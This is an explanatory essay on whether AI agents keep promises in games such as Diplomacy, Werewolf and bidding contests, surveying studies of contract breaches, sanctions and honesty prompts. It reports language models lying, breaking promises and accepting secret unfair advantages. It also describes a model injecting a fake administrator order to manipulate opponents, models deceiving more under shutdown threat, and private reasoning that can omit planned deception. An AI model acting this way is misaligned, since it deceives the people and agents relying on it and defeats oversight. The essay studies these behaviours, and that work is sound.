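With the best settings, the agent kept 99.8% of peace contracts and 99.7% of contracts about exact orders. The breaches usually came late, on average in turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns for peace contracts, and in turn 93 of 110 for contracts about exact orders. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

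The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. This figure doesn't measure how much breaking the contract helped, because the agent waited for favourable positions and would probably have won many of those games anyway.

Its overall advantage was tiny. If every game has one winner, winning 1.7% more often means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% for each opponent. With 40,000 games, a rough 95% interval for that 1.7% is about three percentage points either way. The researchers also selected the best of many settings, which tends to favor lucky ones, so the advantage may not be real. The experiment is still good evidence that frequent betrayal no longer helped the betrayer.

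### When a betrayal pays

A simple calculation shows why the breaches came late. Suppose a betrayal gains *g* now and costs *c* in each of *n* later turns. It pays when

g > n · c.

Suppose a betrayal raises an agent's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, and punishment lowers it by 1 point in each remaining turn. With ten turns left, the betrayal loses 4 points overall. With three turns left it gains 3, and in the last turn the agent keeps all 6. Doubling the punishment to 2 points per turn moves the break-even point from six turns before the end to three. But punishment can't deter a betrayal in the last turn, because no turns remain in which to punish it.

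If everyone knows when the game will end, players may have no reason to keep a promise in any turn. Nobody has a reason to keep one in the last turn, so a player in the turn before has no future cooperation to lose by breaking one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the proof for a repeated game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, refusing to help is the only rational choice in every round.

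An uncertain ending helps deter betrayal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare ways to sustain cooperation among language models. After each round of their repeated games, they flip a biased coin to decide whether to play another. If the game continues with probability δ after each turn, the expected number of later turns is δ / (1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 this is nine, so a betrayal in the example gains 6 points and loses 9 on average, whenever it happens. Diplomacy usually has no fixed last turn either, but players can see when somebody is close to the 18 centres needed to win.

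Whether a breach is worthwhile depends on the strength of retaliation as well as the time left. With peace contracts, the Learned Deviator's breaches came about 19 turns before the end on average. A gain of 6 points would then be worthwhile only if retaliation took away less than about 0.3 points per turn. The agent's second threshold makes it wait until retaliation is weak, which reduces the loss per turn as well as the number of turns left.

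Some agents keep cooperating on the last turn, when nobody can punish them for defecting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often 25 language models cooperated in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56% of the time in the last round, while human players typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth.

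An agent that can't treat the last turn differently is also easier to deter. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player must use the same probability of cooperating with a loyal partner in every round, so it can't save its betrayal for the end. Suppose two players earn 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, while a lone defector earns 3. With the probability fixed across rounds, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains full cooperation in any game of at least three rounds. The Learned Deviator, by contrast, uses thresholds to choose when to break an agreement.

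### Learning a norm from other agents' sanctions

Kramár and colleagues gave their agents an exact definition of a breach. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead had agents learn what counts as a breach from what other agents punish, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*.

In one of the two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster when it makes up more of the field, so everyone benefits if the group settles on a single colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent can zap another at short range to freeze it for a while. If the frozen agent is zapped again soon afterwards, it also loses 10 points.

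Each agent has a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The classifier learns from a shared record of what agents saw each time they had an opportunity to zap, and whether they did. An agent earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval. In the main experiments, it loses twice as much for zapping when its classifier doesn't predict disapproval.

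Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more than groups without the bonus, even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped. The total amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the gain came from punishing more consistently. When agents could learn only from sanctions they had seen themselves, groups still did better than without the classifier, but not as well as with the shared record.

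Unlike in the Diplomacy experiments, the norm here doesn't have to be written down in advance, and agents that suffered no harm can join in the punishment. An agent that breaks the norm therefore risks punishment from others besides the partner it betrayed.

But the agents learn to avoid whatever the group happens to punish. Some groups settled on blue berries, which were nobody's favourite, because of chance behaviour early on. Similarly, an agent that learned from a Diplomacy league whose players punished only clumsy lies might learn to lie more skilfully.

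This kind of learning is still difficult for language models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model into a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as an unusual way to queue, and marks anyone who breaks it with a red cross. After 200 steps of practice, the best model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves but learned little from seeing others sanctioned, which removes much of the benefit of making sanctions public.

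### Unnoticed breaches

All these sanctions depend on somebody noticing the breach. If the victim notices with probability *q*, the expected penalty for a betrayal falls to *q* · *n* · *c*. In the earlier example with ten turns left, a victim who notices half the time imposes an expected penalty of 5 points, so a betrayal that gains 6 points leaves the betrayer better off.

Formal contracts make *q* equal to 1, but they can't cover many of the lies that people tell in Diplomacy, such as a false report about a third player or a vague assurance of friendship. A player who suspects such a lie may also be wrong, as people often seem to have been in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, and then the sanction falls on an honest ally.

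### The cost of punishing

Punishment can also hurt the punisher. Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose between an option that gives it a 20% chance of winning and the breaker 25%, and one that gives it 17% and the breaker 15%. With α = 1, the options score −5 and 2, so it chooses the second and gives up 3 percentage points of its own chance of winning. The other five players' combined chance rises from 55% to 68% without any action on their part.

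An agent that cared only about winning would prefer to leave the punishing to others. Tewolde and colleagues call such players second-order free riders. Like Vinitsky and colleagues with their bonus, Kramár and colleagues avoided the problem by building a tendency to punish into their agents. They found that if agents could change this behaviour, a population of Sanctioning Agents would be close to stable but not fully so. Agents might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that this could gradually erode cooperation.

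A developer also can't assume that a language model will punish sensibly. Several experiments use a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more when they can pay to punish those who give little. But in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models. One possible reason appears in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), where some models punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before anyone had a record to judge.

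Models may also prefer to leave punishment to an authority. In 30 trials in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed which rules to adopt. They never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another, but they did propose penalties for an overseer to administer, as stewards do in racing.

Binding agreements remove the need for a volunteer. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree in advance to transfer reward to one another under specified conditions, and the system makes the transfers automatically. In Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, contracts of this kind and trusted mediators produced the most cooperation between capable models. But somebody has to enforce the contracts, and enforcing them in a Diplomacy league would make it a different game.

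### Keeping promises only while it pays

Sanctions change what an agent gains from a breach but give it no other reason to keep its word. The Learned Deviator keeps 99.8% of its contracts, a much better record than most people would expect from a Diplomacy player. But its thresholds select the contracts that are most profitable to break, at moments when the victims can do least about it, so the average understates the risk to an ally when a breach would matter most.

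Kramár and colleagues suggest repeating games against the same opponents or keeping records of each player's conduct. A betrayal in the last turn of one game would then hurt the traitor in the next. The records would need to show why a player broke a contract or attacked somebody, because otherwise a player who punished a traitor could be mistaken for one. They would also need to identify players across games, which is difficult in an anonymous league like the one Cicero joined.

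## Telling language-model players to be honest

GT Sophy, Cicero and the contract-making agents were each built for a single game. A developer can avoid most of the work of building such an agent by using a general-purpose language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. The developer describes the position and the task in a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and can add a conduct norm as a short instruction such as "do not lie to your allies".

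An instruction to be honest can conflict with the rest of the prompt, which usually tells the model to win. There is also no game-specific reward for honesty, so whether the model follows the instruction depends mostly on its general training.

### Diplomacy as text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) describes a system that lets unmodified language models play Diplomacy and exchange messages with other players. The model receives a list of units and supply centres instead of a map. For each of its own units, the text also gives the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres it could take. The prompt also contains past orders, a private diary, and the model's relationship with each power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

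The models write their messages at the same time and can address one player, several or everybody. In the main tests, they had three rounds of messages before each set of orders. Each model then chooses from a list of all its legal moves. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the system tries again, and if that fails, the unit holds its position. The game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of orders.

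To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, and stopped the games after the in-game year 1925. They kept the prompts minimal to see how the models behaved without coaching. They did not test a prompt that asks for honesty.

### Which promises the models broke

For four of the models, the researchers measured how often France kept its promises over eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept them. The table gives the share of each kind of promise that France broke.

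| Model | Non-aggression and defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Across all promises, Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest rate, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the highest, at 51.2%. These rates aren't comparable with Wongkamjan and colleagues' 0.8% for Cicero, which was a share of all messages.

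Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but passivity would explain the table about as well. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires a correct order for the right unit on the right turn. These models often did nothing. For example, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds before the researchers improved its prompts. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a passive player that made its promises sincerely would produce the same pattern.

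The gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 is harder to explain this way, because it comes mostly from promises that a passive player would keep. Kimi-K2 broke its non-aggression and neutrality promises well over twice as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash. However, the sample was small, at eight games per model, and GPT-4o's labels showed only moderate agreement when the researchers repeated the labelling.

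### The public games of 2025

The test system grew out of games that Alex Duffy, the paper's first author, launched with the media company Every in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The makers' launch notice on Product Hunt, also titled *AI Diplomacy*, describes o3 as a "master manipulator" that won by lying. Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when losing.

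Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win, and o3 led a coalition against it while secretly protecting it from elimination. Then o3 changed course and won the game itself. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns.

None of these accounts gives a rate of broken promises, and the later count of promises didn't include o3 or Claude Opus 4. The makers also wanted the games to be fun to watch, so they had a reason to retell the dramatic ones.

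The AAAI paper offers some indirect evidence. As most models gained supply centres, their relationships with other powers worsened sharply. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, which fits its peaceful reputation. The results for o3 fit less well with its reputation as a master manipulator, since one would expect a manipulator's lead to grow when it could talk. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, centres and early victory. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

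Every updated its article about the games in September 2026, but the list of players still consisted of 2025 models.

### Prompts for attacking and for persuading

Prompts can change how a model plays. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts to stop models from wasting turns. In the mildest, they told a model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second. In the strongest, they told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards" and required it to name the centres it would capture. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, 40.8% and then 24.1% as the prompts grew more aggressive. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine out of ten games with the strongest prompt, up from three out of ten before.

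The researchers don't report how these prompts affected promises. The prompts may have led the model to keep some kinds of promise more often and break others more often, since a bolder player is more likely to join an attack it has promised to support, but also more likely to invade a neighbour it has promised to leave alone. The strongest prompt made the model fill in a specific item before it moved. A developer could try the same for honesty by making the model list its outstanding promises before it writes its orders.

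In another experiment, the researchers set up a position from 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships using one of six persuasion methods, and tried each method 20 times with each of three models. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Apologies also did fairly well, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had almost no effect. The researchers called the apologies sincere, but "sincere" describes the instruction rather than what Turkey planned to do, and each trial ended before Turkey could act on its words.

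The sixth method was a jailbreak, a text meant to make a model obey commands it should ignore. Turkey inserted a fake administrator's order into its messages, which worked 31% of the time. This trick attacks the program playing the opponent, so it has no real equivalent among human Diplomacy players. A fair-play instruction for language models should probably forbid it even in games that allow all ordinary lies.

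### Lies that the role requires

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who must pass as villagers. In Among Us, secret impostors eliminate the crew, while the remaining crew hold meetings to vote out suspects. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Among Us as a test because impostors have to deceive to survive. An impostor that truthfully answered "are you the impostor?" would lose. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains a model to play Werewolf, compares such deception to bluffing in poker.

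*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) doesn't count a werewolf's claim to be a villager as a failure of honesty, because the game permits deception. That is the right answer for Werewolf, but whether a game permits deception is too broad a test. Diplomacy also permits lying, so the same reasoning would excuse every broken promise in that game.

It makes more sense to ask whether a player can succeed in its role without lying. A Diplomacy player can refuse to promise anything, or keep a promise and still win, but an impostor has to lie about its identity. High rates of lying by impostors are therefore weak evidence of whether the same model would keep its word as an ally.

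A model can also be a bad partner without being dishonest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models choose how much to pay into a common pot. When the models had no manager and could not communicate, Grok cooperated only 16% of the time and Qwen never did. But Grok deceived others in 0.9% of cases, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. An instruction to cooperate would therefore require different behavior from Grok than an instruction to be honest.

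For a promise to be voluntary, the model also has to have made it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tells each model what it has supposedly announced, then asks it to choose the action that maximises its outcome. When breaking the announcement would benefit the model and leave the group no worse off, the six models broke it 54% to 68% of the time on average, including 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.9% for GPT-5. The models gave little weight to announcements made in their name, but they might not have made those promises themselves.

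### Asking for honesty in a bidding contest

To test an honesty instruction, researchers have to change that instruction and little else. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses one prompt with an instruction to maximise the model's score, and another that adds instructions to cooperate as much as possible, avoid deception and not harm the opponent's performance. If the second prompt changed the results, researchers couldn't tell which of the added instructions was responsible.

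*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in a bidding contest with 50 scenarios. Two agents competed for a client's contract, and each knew its true skills, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and the auditor, which compared them with the facts. The bidders were GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Grok-4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

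The researchers define deception as intentionally misleading others to raise the chance of winning. In practice, they count a session as deceptive if the agent makes at least one false claim. When the prompt didn't mention deception, this happened in 84–94% of single-bid sessions, depending on the model. Explicit permission to deceive raised the range to 90–98%, but no model won more than 12% of bids either way. In longer exchanges, permission increased lying in all seven pairings and never raised the reported win rate.

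Ying and colleagues then let each agent reflect on one session and rewrite its own instructions. They told some agents to favour truthful strategies, told others to favour misleading ones, and gave the rest no guidance. With honesty guidance, Gemini won every bid, and about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% after unguided reflection.

That looks like a success for the honesty instruction, but another measure got worse. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, up from about 3.7 after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues call this greater "rhetorical intensity", although they define it as a count of false claims. If the auditor counted correctly, the agents told more lies in fewer turns. The comparison may also favour honesty guidance, since the unguided figures match those of agents explicitly allowed to deceive.

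The paper concludes that deceptive strategies carry over to new situations better than honest ones. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every bid after deception guidance, while Qwen won 67% after honesty guidance. If Qwen tried each scenario once, it won nine bids after deception guidance and six after honesty guidance, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Pressure to win

In the game used for *Lying to Win* (2026), none of the models deceived when the prompt framed the game as an ordinary competition, but some did when it threatened them with shutdown. GPT-4o remained honest even then. An honesty instruction might therefore appear to work perfectly in a match without such a threat because the model would not have lied anyway.

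Language models seem to have a modest incentive to lie in negotiations. *PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 negotiations between language models. A side that lied more than its opponent by one standard deviation took about 1.9 percentage points more of the shared gains. A reputation one standard deviation better went with a share about 1.8 points smaller. These are correlations, so they don't prove that lying caused the larger share.

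*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models to earn more from bargaining made them stronger bargainers but less honest. A developer who writes an honesty prompt and then trains the model on its results may therefore be undermining the prompt.

### Telling the other players that somebody knows

Changing what the other players know can also reduce deception. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts four language models in front of four rooms, three with food and one a death room. An agent scores 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and −1 if it enters the death room. Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is deadly.

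If all four avoid the death room and spread out, two of them get 2 points and two get 1, an average of 1.5. If one agent goes to the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and score 2. Deception therefore gains the informed agent about half a point on average and lowers the group's total from 6 to 5.

The researchers ran 392 games in each condition, and each of eight models was the informed agent in 49 of them. They prompted every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, but did not instruct any agent to deceive. The informed agent still acted deceptively in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

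Casey and colleagues count withholding needed information as deception, which is close to requiring candour. In 69% of its games, Grok 4.6 either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent somebody else to the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, which almost any definition would count as deception. Claude Opus 4's reputation for peaceful play in Diplomacy is evidently a poor guide to how a later Claude model will behave in a different game.

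In one variation, the prompt told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. Pressure from the other players sharply reduced deception in six of the eight models, to 18% for Claude Opus 5 and to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at high rates. But outright false statements rose from one game to 42, as some agents that would have stayed silent lied instead. In 39 of those games, the informed agent denied having the information when another agent asked.

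The change also made honesty more useful. In the original game, at least one agent entered the death room in 88% of games where the informed agent was honest, partly because others doubted its warnings. When all the agents knew that such information existed, this happened in only one of 229 honest games. By contrast, telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 5, whose rate fell from 100% to 76%.

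Neither variation included an instruction to be honest. To estimate how much an agent loses by being honest, Casey and colleagues shifted the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a direction associated with honest answers. At the strongest setting, deception fell from 86% to zero, and the share of games in which the informed agent had a food room to itself fell from 80% to 27%. Some of that loss may be due to the setup, because the other agents responded faster and could claim a room first.

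### Over ten rounds

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,520 games, each with five agents and ten rounds. In every round, each agent privately wrote a plan, publicly announced an action and then chose what to do. A commitment counts as broken in the study if the agent's action differs from its announcement.

When all five agents were copies of one model, the results depended heavily on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split the bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke 90% to 100% of its announcements in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of them in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and at least 33% by the fifth round. A short test can therefore overstate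 or understate a model's honesty.

Some broken announcements did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if all had ordered the expensive one. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) includes a control for such cases, in which a player's message can't influence the other player's decision. A model that contradicts itself just as often in the control is probably inconsistent rather than deceptive.

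Shi and colleagues did not vary the instruction, and none of these experiments tests an honesty prompt over a full game of Diplomacy. Memory is also a problem in a long game. Duffy and colleagues say their prompt includes past orders and the diary, but they don't mention old messages. If the prompt leaves those out, a model can't keep a promise from three game years earlier unless it wrote it down.

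### A model's own account of its plans

The private plans in Shi and colleagues' games seem to show what an agent meant to do when it made a promise, which Cicero's critics had no record of. Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches followed a private plan that already differed from the announcement. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was only 4.5%, so when the model broke an announcement there, it had usually planned to keep it.

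Shi and colleagues call this self-reported premeditation, because a written plan is generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the action. Cicero's recorded intent was a direct input to its message writer, whereas a language model's plan is not guaranteed to influence its later choices. Casey and colleagues excluded their agents' private thoughts from the measurements because a model can leave a deception out of those thoughts if its input indicates that they are recorded.

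A model's stated reasons can even contradict its decision. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers competing models a secret, unfair advantage. In one published answer, Claude 4.5 first refuses, then argues that using every available edge is "strategically justified". GPT-4.1 accepted the offer in all 40 published explanations, always citing winning or survival, and in ten of them it added that others might get the same chance later.

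Agents' later reports of their own deception have similar limits. In Ying and colleagues' contest, agents given honesty guidance or no guidance identified all of their deceptive behaviour when asked. When guided to deceive, Gemini identified only 67% of it and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, but the models may have used a narrower definition of deception than the auditor.

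When a model writes a plan to lie and then carries it out, the plan is still fairly good evidence of dishonesty, because it predicted the act. A plan that mentions no deception is much weaker evidence of honesty, since a model can break its word without first writing that it intends to.
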